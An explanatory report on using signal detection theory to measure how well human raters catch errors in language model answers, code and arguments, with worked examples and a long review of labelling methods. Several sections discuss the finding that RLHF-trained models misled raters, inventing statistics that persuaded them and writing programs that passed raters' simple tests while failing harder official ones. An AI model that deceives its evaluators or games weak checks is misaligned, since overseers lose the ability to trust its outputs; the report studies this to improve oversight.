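# Scoring partly correct answers, code and arguments when measuring how well human raters detect errors

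## How signal detection measures rater approval, and why mixed outputs are a problem

Signal detection theory is a method for measuring how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for receivers that picked weak radio signals out of static, and psychologists soon applied it to people listening for faint tones. It is now also used in medical diagnosis, lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. More recently, researchers have applied it to raters who approve or reject answers, programs and arguments written by language models.

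Developers use such verdicts to evaluate models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of a model's outputs, trains a "reward model" to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the original model until its outputs earn high predicted scores. When a rater approves wrong answers, the evaluation becomes less accurate, and training also rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

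*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs before and after RLHF. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF made the models barely more correct, but the share of wrong programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

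When raters approve a larger share of wrong outputs, they may have become worse at seeing errors or readier to approve. That share alone is not enough to tell which happened. Signal detection analysis separates the two problems, which call for different remedies.

### Four outcomes, two rates

The analysis needs a reference label for every output, which is the verdict the analyst treats as true, based on tests, experts or sources. The analyst must also decide which kind of output is the "signal". Here the signal is a flawed output, and rejecting an output counts as answering "yes, I detect it". In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed analyzing human checks of AI outputs this way, with errors as the signal. Studies of factory inspection likewise treat the unacceptable item as the signal.

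| | Rater rejects | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output | False alarm | Correct approval |

(Textbooks call the bottom-right cell a "correct rejection", because the observer correctly says no. With rejection as the "yes" response, that name would be hopelessly confusing.)

The hit rate H is the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the rater rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-approval rate is 1 − F, so H and F together fully describe the rater's performance.

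Suppose a rater reads 100 short answers, each either right or wrong. Fifty are wrong, and the rater rejects 40 of them, so the hit rate H is 0.80. The other 50 are right, and the rater rejects 5 of them, so the false-alarm rate F is 0.10.

### The evidence scale and the cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that the rater's impression of how wrong an output seems is a single value on a scale. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this value the decision variable. Flawed outputs produce higher values on average, but the values vary because some errors are obvious and others are well hidden, some sound outputs look suspicious, and the rater's attention wanders. The values form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed outputs further up the scale than the curve for sound ones. The rater picks a cut-off and rejects everything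 above it.

H is then the share of the area under the flawed curve that lies above the cut-off, and F is the same share for the sound curve. Both rates rise when the rater lowers the cut-off and fall when the rater raises it. A rater can raise H and lower F together only by getting better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, which moves the curves further apart.

Two numbers summarise the picture. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the peaks. The formulas are

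d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into standard normal units: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell flawed from sound at all. A positive c means that the rater leans towards approving, and a negative c means a lean towards rejecting.

For the rater above, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. These values match the curves. If the sound curve peaks at 0, the cut-off is at 1.28, because ten per cent of that curve lies above it. The flawed curve peaks at 2.12, so the midpoint between the peaks is 1.06, and the cut-off is 0.22 above it. This rater distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones well and is slightly more lenient than a neutral rater.

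The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If that is false, d′ will shift when the rater's cut-off shifts, although it is meant to stay constant. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful of the two assumptions, and note that it cannot be tested with plain yes-or-no verdicts. It can be tested with graded confidence ratings, because each step on the confidence scale acts as a separate cut-off and yields its own pair of H and F. The curve for flawed outputs may well be the wider of the two, because these outputs range from one slip in a long answer to complete nonsense.

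### Papers that run the other way

Many papers treat a correct output as the signal, the opposite of the convention used here. In Wen and colleagues' study, a "false positive" means approving a wrong output, which this report calls a miss. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who receive a recommendation from an AI system. It counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, so a negative c in its results means a lean towards accepting advice.

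Reversing which outputs count as the signal and which response counts as a "yes" turns H into 1 − F and F into 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign.

Berger and colleagues report that, across ten datasets, when the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In their terms, H is 0.34 and F is 0.20, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of 0.63, indicating a marked reluctance to accept the AI's answer. If flawed advice is treated as the signal instead, H is 0.80, F is 0.66, d′ is still 0.43 and c is −0.63. This hit rate is the same as the rater's in the worked example, but these people achieved it largely by rejecting both right and wrong advice.

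Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses its meaning even when two papers define the signal the same way. It is safest to check what a paper counts as a hit and then check its formula.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

A rater who rejects all 50 flawed outputs has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound outputs. The perfect hit rate becomes 50.5/51 = 0.990, and 5 false alarms out of 50 become 5.5/51 = 0.108, which gives d′ = 3.57 and c = −0.55. Advocates of this "log-linear" correction apply it to every rater so that all get the same treatment. It changes ordinary scores little. The rater with 40 hits and 5 false alarms goes from a d′ of 2.12 to 2.06.

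The correction matters a great deal at the ceiling. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the signal is an AI-generated face, and Claude Fable 5 caught every one. Without the correction, software has to replace infinity with an arbitrary limit, which gave a d′ of 5.50 and a c of −2.00. With the correction, they were 3.41 and −0.97. For GPT-5.5, which was not at the ceiling, the correction only lowered d′ from 2.49 to 2.42.

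Even a corrected value at the ceiling should be interpreted with some caution, since it partly depends on the number of flawed outputs in the test. A perfect score gives z(H) = 1.69 with 10 flawed outputs and 3.09 with 500.

### What accuracy hides

The comparison below shows why it isn't enough to report how often a rater is right. It includes rater A, from the worked example, and two others who read the same 50 flawed and 50 sound answers.

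| Rater | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 26 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 75% | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| C | 38 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 75% | 1.35 | −0.03 |

Raters B and C are equally accurate, and A is more accurate than both. But B distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones as well as A does. B approves anything without an obvious error, so an instruction to be stricter might be all B needs. C has no particular bias toward approving or rejecting but is worse at detecting errors, which that instruction would not fix. More time, better tools or more expertise might help C.

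Accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. If 90% of the outputs are sound, a rater who approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time but has a d′ of 0.

These raters are invented, but the same pattern appears in real data, at least when AI models do the judging. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models decide when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correctly using the tool and correctly not using it), at 0.65 and 0.64. But one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it should not have.

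Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell while sensitivity changed little. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained an error planted by the experimenters. Some recommendations came with an account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its work, and the experimenters varied how elaborate that account was. Pooled accuracy was 0.80 with no account and 0.70 with the most elaborate one. It fell because the models rejected 60% of the sound recommendations instead of 39%, while still catching 99% to 100% of the errors. The criterion, c, went from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity, d′, stayed between 2.25 and 2.68 across the four levels of detail. With hit rates this close to 100%, a handful of misses would change d′ noticeably, so the rise in false alarms is the firmer result.

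Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias rather than tired eyes.

This is also why the rise in misses after RLHF has two possible explanations. If the raters in that experiment also rejected fewer correct programs after RLHF, much of the rise could come from a greater willingness to approve programs. If they rejected at least as many correct programs as before, they had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

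### One wrong date

The analysis so far assumes that the reference labels correctly sort every output as either flawed or sound. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that the standard theory needs every case to fall into one of two categories that do not overlap. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, where the experimenter defines the signal, but outside the laboratory signals often come in degrees. Their main example is air traffic control. Regulations define exactly how close two aircraft must come to count as in conflict, yet controllers may treat a wider gap as urgent in crowded airspace and a narrower one as routine in level flight.

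Long model outputs often mix correct and incorrect statements. For example, an answer might make ten statements about the Suez Canal, nine of them correct and one giving the opening date as 1859 instead of 1869. If Rater A, who has already judged 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, approves this answer, it is unclear whether the approval should count as a miss.

Suppose a rater approves an answer that contains one minor error. If the analyst counts any answer with a false statement as flawed, the approval is a miss, and the hit rate H falls from 40/50 to 40/51. If the analyst forgives one minor error, the approval is correct, and the false-alarm rate F falls from 5/50 to 5/51. Had the rater rejected the answer, H would have risen to 41/51 under the strict rule, and F would have risen to 6/51 under the lenient one. The rater's behaviour is the same under both rules, but the choice of rule changes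 H and F before any z-scores are calculated, and no formula applied afterwards can remove its effect.

How one partly correct answer is classified hardly matters. But if most of the long answers in a test contain an error somewhere, the classification rule determines which pile most of the test goes into. The rule affects c as well as d′, because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint depends on which outputs make up each curve. Suppose a strict rule fills the flawed pile with small slips, so that its curve peaks at 1.00 instead of 2.12 while the sound curve stays put. Rater A's cut-off is still 1.28, but c rises from 0.22 to 0.78, which makes A look lenient. Dong and colleagues make the general point that in tests with yes-or-no labels, the measured criterion depends on the test's mix of examples, so it does not carry over from one test to another.

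Studies decide how to classify partly correct outputs, often in a single line of the methods section. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every one of its unit tests (small automatic checks, 34 per problem on average), so failing one test counted the same as failing all of them. For questions about a passage, the model had to choose an option and argue for it, but only the option counted. A right choice supported by an invented quotation was therefore classed as correct, and a rater who rejected it because of the quotation would have made a false alarm under this rule. Both rules are defensible, but the one for programs is stricter. Langer and colleagues similarly observe that nobody can count detections of unfair outputs until someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

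Analysts can score partly correct outputs with three kinds of rule. A response-level threshold sets how much error, or what kind of error, makes the whole output count as flawed. Claim-level scoring labels each claim separately, where a claim is the smallest part of an output that the analyst judges by itself, such as a factual statement or a step of reasoning. Severity weighting gives each error a number for how much it counts relative to others, so that a wrong date in a history answer can count less than a wrong dose in a medical one.

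## Labelling the errors in factual answers, code and arguments

Analysts have to find the errors in an output before they can apply any scoring rule. They usually compare factual answers with sources, run tests on code, and check an argument's conclusion, its reasoning or both. All of these methods miss some errors, so when a rater rejects an output over a real error that the labels omit, analysts wrongly count a false alarm.

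### Splitting a factual answer into claims

The usual procedure comes from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits a long answer into short claims that each carry one piece of information, then checks every claim against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. The Suez Canal answer with nine correct statements and one wrong date would score 0.90.

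A model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping. SAFE, a method that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, therefore also measures how much an answer covers. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the formulas for an answer with N claims, of which the source supports S:

precision = S / N

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

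K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. If K is 18, an answer with 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.50 and an F1@K of 0.60. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the standard of completeness then depends on the models being tested. The formula also gives nine supported claims about side issues the same credit as nine that answer the question.

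There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The paper tests a split for "entailment" and "coverage" rather than seeking the smallest possible claims. Entailment means that the claims must be true if the original text is true. Otherwise, the labels could include an error that is not in the answer. Coverage means that the claims must include everything in the text that someone could verify, since a real error could otherwise go unlabelled.

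Overlapping claims can also distort the score by counting one error several times. Suppose the software turns the wrong date in the Suez answer into three claims: that the canal opened in 1859, that it opened in the 1850s and that it opened before 1860. The one mistake counts as three errors, and the score drops from 9/10 to 9/12, or 0.75. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) rules this out by requiring that no claim follow logically from the others. It also requires the same set of elementary claims for every comparison. In a study of raters, this means splitting the outputs once, before anyone sees the verdicts, and scoring every rater against the same list.

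Even careful splitting has drawbacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed, because splitting can improve accuracy but also adds noise. None of the work it covers provides a test to guarantee that a true statement will split into true claims.

### When a source is silent

If a checker finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false or the source may not cover it. Jafari and colleagues therefore labelled claims as supported, contradicted or not supported. They tested six models on three datasets, and "not supported" was the most common label throughout. In biographies, the retrieved documents supported only 6% to 14% of the models' claims. An analyst who treats every unsupported claim as an error would label nearly all of those biographies as flawed, leaving hardly any sound ones for estimating the false-alarm rate. Counting only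 contradicted claims as errors would label far fewer of the same biographies as flawed.

The low shares probably reflect the retrieved documents as much as the models. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, found that sources supported 84% of the claims in a model's answers to open-ended questions, including requests for biographies. The studies used different models and prompts, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

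Some checkers also allow partial support. In *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a partly supported claim scores 0.5 and an uncertain one scores 0. When the same researchers graded whole answers, they gave an uncertain answer 0.25, reasoning that a hedged answer still gives the reader some information. Such scores may be reasonable for ranking models, but for signal detection analysis someone still has to decide whether 0.5 counts as flawed or sound.

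### Omissions and misleading selections

An answer can contain only true claims and still be bad. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. One question was about the trial runs of a microphone array. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it never mentioned the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. A checker that looks only at the claims in the answer cannot record this complaint. If the labels come from such a checker, rejecting the answer for this reason counts as a false alarm by the rater.

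To label omissions, analysts need a list of what a good answer should contain. Jafari and colleagues extracted theirs from documents that a search retrieved for each question. Information retrieval researchers have used similar lists since 2003, made up of "nuggets", facts that assessors mark as either vital to an answer or merely good to have.

Such lists work best when the question has one answer. Nobody can say exactly which facts a short biography of F. Scott Fitzgerald must include. Wanner and colleagues removed the key information from some answers and then checked whether any vital nugget was missing. For open-ended questions, this check flagged 91% of the altered answers but also 87% of the unaltered ones. Used as a reference label, it would mark almost every answer as flawed.

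True claims can also mislead by omission. For example, an answer might say that a company's profits doubled last year but not that the increase came from selling its headquarters. *SoK* describes this as a limit on formal fact-checking, since a reader can infer more from a sound statement than it supports. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied which facts remain after several language models discuss a news article. It labelled the remaining facts as a set, which counted as misleading if it would probably give a reader a significantly incorrect understanding of the event. Losing a caveat or counterevidence could have this effect even when much of the factual content remained.

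Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped "misleading" from their list of error types because they regarded it as a consequence of other errors. This works if there is a label for the omission that misleads the reader. If the labels cover only the claims in the answer, the only way to record a misleading omission is to judge the whole answer separately.

An answer can also get every step right but put the steps in the wrong order. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give the example of an account of how an everyday object reached its modern form. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Human experts verified a list of checks for each question. Some checks concern the order of steps. Others accept any sufficient selection from a set, such as at least two of seven suitable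 dishes, so an answer does not lose marks for choosing different valid examples.

### Claims of unequal importance

Correct background details can mask a wrong answer to the question itself. Wanner and colleagues tested this with 6,733 questions. For each one, a language model wrote a long answer, then one version that left out the most important piece of information and another that made it false, changing as little else as possible. In the false answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, "Apache" became "Sioux". A model also rated each claim in the answers as vital, somewhat important or less important.

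The results below are for the 3,000 questions that have a single correct answer.

| | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers lacking a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

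FActScore barely changed because the falsified answers contained about 22 claims on average. One false claim in 22 lowers the supported share by 4.5 percentage points, close to the observed drop of 6. Fewer than five of the claims were vital, so one false vital claim lowers the supported share of vital claims by more than 20 points. Removing the key fact changed neither share because it added no false claim.

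The method in the third row looks the most useful for signal detection because it already gives a yes-or-no label for each answer, but it flagged 45% of the unaltered answers. If those answers were all sound, the method would have a hit rate of 0.90, a false-alarm rate of 0.45 and a d′ of only 1.38. For open-ended questions, where it flagged 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the unaltered ones, d′ would be 0.57. Some unaltered answers surely did contain errors, so these figures understate the method's quality. Even so, judging human raters against these labels would be risky without checking a sample by hand.

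Jafari and colleagues gave each fact a weight instead of separating vital claims from the rest. A language model gave every fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, in their main setting, added them to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

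Suppose a question has one central fact rated 5 on both scales, which gives it a weight of 2, and four minor facts rated 2 on both, with a weight of 0.5 each. An answer that gives all the minor facts but omits the central one has an ordinary recall of 4/5, or 0.80, and a weighted recall of 2/4, or 0.50. A fact rated 1 on both scales has a weight of 0, so omitting it doesn't lower an answer's weighted recall.

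The six models in that study tended to cover the most important facts better than they covered the full list. On biographies, unweighted recall of the full list ranged from 3% to 11%. The researchers conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. This holds for two of their three datasets, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

GAMUT sorts its checks into answer-critical, valuable and context, and weights the groups 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights apply to whole groups rather than individual checks, so a long list of minor facts cannot outweigh the few that matter most. GAMUT penalizes contradicting a required fact more than omitting it. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

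In all these studies, a person or a model has to decide what the question is asking for. That is easy for "How many planets are there?" In the answers to Wanner and colleagues' open-ended questions, though, the model marked 11 of 29 claims as vital on average, which gives an answer many chances to fail.

### Why the share of tests passed is not a share of correctness

Programs seem easier to label, because a computer can run them. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, of which there were 34 on average. The share of tests passed depends heavily on how the test writer spread the tests over the program's possible inputs, so it is an unreliable measure of how nearly correct a program is.

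A program that misreads the first line of its input may fail all 34 tests, even though a programmer could fix it in a few seconds. Another program might lose data whenever its input exceeds a certain size, yet pass 33 of the 34 tests (97%) if only one test uses an input that large.

A program can fail a test before any of its logic is checked. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model must write a patch (a change to the code) that makes the project's tests pass. In this case, the test file tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which didn't exist in the submitted code, so the file crashed before running any checks.

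Tests can also cover more than the task requires. OpenAI gives the example of a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate problems. The benchmark's task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given but failed because of the other two. If a rater approves such a fix, scoring against the tests will count this as a missed error, although the rater judged the fix correctly against the task description.

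Estimates of how common such problems are differ. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, which would be 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 were all sound.

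OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from 731. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Software engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete program pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

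Tests written by AI agents may be an especially unreliable source of labels. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks of the result or none. A test without such a check may show only that the program runs without crashing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents made to speed up software. Only one in nine came with a performance test, and for most of the accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them could not show that the change had worked.

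### When maintainers disagree with the tests

Software maintainers judge patches by a broader standard than whether they pass the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

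The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Before the adjustment, their acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test pass rates. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their style or found them too long-winded.

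If an analyst treated the maintainers as raters and the tests as reference labels, these experienced programmers would have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.50. But the maintainers were judging whether they would accept the patch, while the tests checked whether the program behaved as the test cases required, so this rate would not show that the maintainers cannot recognise working code. Researchers who ask raters whether they would accept a program need labels that cover style as well as correctness, but those who ask only whether it is correct should not count clumsy style as an error.

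The maintainers' verdicts were imperfect too. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. Yet on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about small details. The maintainers also had no access to the usual automatic checks, and some of the problems were old, so rejecting a previously accepted patch was not always a mistake.

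METR handled this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. This makes comparisons between groups of patches fairer, but it does not identify which patches the maintainers misjudged, so an analyst still cannot tell how to label each patch.

### Labelling a conclusion or the steps towards it

The simplest way to label an argument is to check whether its conclusion is correct. This takes little effort and is often objective, but it gives a careful argument and a lucky guess the same label. Labelling each step distinguishes them, but labellers must then decide how to label reasoning that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

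Suppose a theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats and 20 more on the balcony, and has sold half of its seats. A model calculates how many seats were sold as follows.

| Step | Follows from what came before? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The rows contain 12 × 15 = 170 seats. | No | No |
| With the balcony, there are 170 + 20 = 190 seats. | Yes | No |
| Half of 190 is 95, so the theatre has sold 95 seats. | Yes | No |

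The rows actually contain 180 seats, and the right answer is 100. The model made one mistake, in the first step, and then reasoned correctly from it. Under the labelling in the middle column, only that step is flawed, while under the labelling in the last column, all three steps are. A rater who marks only the first step therefore catches every error under the middle column's labelling but a third of them under the last column's. A rater who marks all three steps catches every error under both, but has two false alarms under the middle column's labelling.

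Now suppose the model makes another mistake in the second step and writes 170 + 20 = 200. It will then reach the correct conclusion, 100 seats. Labelling only the conclusion would mark this argument as sound, although two of its three steps contain bad arithmetic.

It is best to record whether each step is false and whether the reasoning goes wrong there, along with the earlier step from which any inherited error came. If the study is about whether raters can find the source of a mistake, the analyst can then count only the steps where the reasoning goes wrong. If it is about whether readers would form false beliefs, every false statement matters, including the inherited ones. In either case, the raters need to know which kind of error to mark.

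Written explanations raise the same issue. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a question about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for "blade vortex interaction", a source of rotor noise. The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and then gave a consistent explanation based on the wrong physics. A non-expert might find it convincing because the later sentences fit the first one. Someone who labels each sentence by itself could count this one mistake as half a dozen errors.

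Errors can also occur together without one causing the next. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models five related factual questions in a single prompt. After three wrong answers in a row, the chance of a correct answer fell from 45% to 24%. The researchers suggest that errors build on each other. But a model that knows little about an obscure topic will tend to get several questions about it wrong, which could produce much of the same pattern. An analyst should therefore mark an error as inherited only if the later step uses the earlier one.

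### The labels in Wen and colleagues' study

Wen and colleagues labelled the model's output by its conclusion on one task and by a set of tests on the other. The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct option for each question. The model received two options, chose one and argued for it, but the label depended only on its choice.

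Labelling each response by whether its answer was right suited the raters' task, which was to choose the right option rather than grade the argument. But these labels cannot be used to measure how well raters notice invented evidence, and the models invented plenty of it, both before and after RLHF. In one case, a model trained with RLHF made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing with its wrong answer. If the model had invented equally false statistics to support the right option, the same reaction would have counted as a correct approval.

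If the researchers had labelled every output with invented evidence as flawed, many approvals scored as correct would have counted as missed errors. The size of the change would depend on how often the model supported a right choice with invented evidence, which a label for the choice alone does not record. The comparison before and after RLHF might also change, because raters found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. Some arguments from before RLHF were easy to dismiss, such as one that began by defending option A and ended by defending option B.

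On the programming task, which used the APPS problem collection, the strict rule hid a different kind of variation. The researchers show two wrong programs for the same problem. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and the one from after RLHF passed only 26.8%. Yet the second program passed every test the rater had written, whereas programs from before RLHF often failed the rater's first test. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions. The program that did worse on the official tests was therefore more convincing. Both programs are labelled flawed, so approving either counts equally as a miss.

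The raters wrote only a few tests of their own, generally with simple inputs. Training on this task rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This plausibly taught it to write programs that handle simple cases and fail on harder ones.

The researchers measured the rise in approvals of wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the difficulty of the problems cannot explain the rise. The choice of problems therefore depends on the labels. If the researchers had counted a program that failed one test out of 34 as correct, some problems would have dropped out of the comparison.

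Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted only 75% and 100% as approval. A rater who chose 50% for a wrong program therefore scored a hit even without finding anything wrong with it.

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object to how the original researchers trained the model. On the questions about passages, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not assess whether an answer was right and could reward only how convincing it sounded. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. On the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged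 dense, hard-to-read code.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, the one that used a general reward model for questions about passages. They gave both models the full text, used a newer model and changed the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had hardly changed in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluation of the outputs.

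The original study used flawed rewards deliberately, its researchers replied, to imitate human supervisors who have too little time to check a long text. They said that they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting texts short is common in practice, at least outside the largest laboratories.

The objection is strong when applied to ordinary RLHF. A model that cannot see the information it needs can learn little except how to sound right, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to better-designed training. But the objection concerns why the model produced misleading outputs. It does not change the labels, or the finding that these raters approved more of the wrong outputs after this training, so the outputs are still a useful sample of convincing errors for studying raters.

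### When the reference labels are wrong

Some reference labels are wrong, although the calculations so far treat them all as correct. Even a small share of wrong labels can make a good rater look mediocre.

Take rater A again, who judged 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10. Suppose that 10% of the labels in each group are swapped at random. The pile labelled "flawed" now contains 45 flawed outputs and 5 sound ones, and the reverse is true of the other pile. If e is the share of swapped labels, the rates that the analyst observes are

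observed H = (1 − e)H + eF = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73

observed F = (1 − e)F + eH = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17

The rater's d′ appears to fall from 2.12 to 1.57, although the rater's behaviour has not changed. With these labels, even a perfect rater would get an H of 0.90, an F of 0.10 and a d′ of 2.56.

Wrong labels distort these measures more when flawed outputs are rare. If only 10 of 100 outputs are flawed and 10% of the labels in each group are again swapped, the outputs labelled "flawed" will include 9 flawed ones and 9 sound ones. Observed H drops to 0.45 and d′ to 1.11, while c rises from 0.22 to 0.68, so the rater also looks far more lenient.

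Labelling mistakes are often biased in one direction. The next table uses the earlier set of 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs to show how different kinds of labelling mistake change the same rater's results.

| Reference labels | Observed H | Observed F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 10% swapped in each group | 0.73 | 0.17 | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| Thin tests pass 10 flawed outputs | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.63 | −0.03 |
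| Strict tests fail 10 sound outputs | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| Labels omit 5 errors that the rater also missed | 0.89 | 0.09 | 2.56 | 0.06 |

Thin tests make the rater seem readier to reject, because some justified rejections now count as false alarms. Overly strict tests make the rater seem more lenient. The middle rows assume that the rater treats mislabelled outputs the same way as other outputs of their true kind. The last row is the most troubling, because d′ goes up when the labeller and the rater overlook the same errors, which makes the rater seem better at detecting errors than they are.

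This can easily happen when experts provide the labels. In the second phase of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, ten scientists judged answers about papers they had written themselves. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or journal titles, without prompting. Eight found such errors when given a checklist that included them. If the labels came from the first reading, a rater who also ignored citations would not lose points for it.

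An error rate of 10% is not unusually high. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were correct, it agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. This agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because the model and the annotator can make the same mistake.

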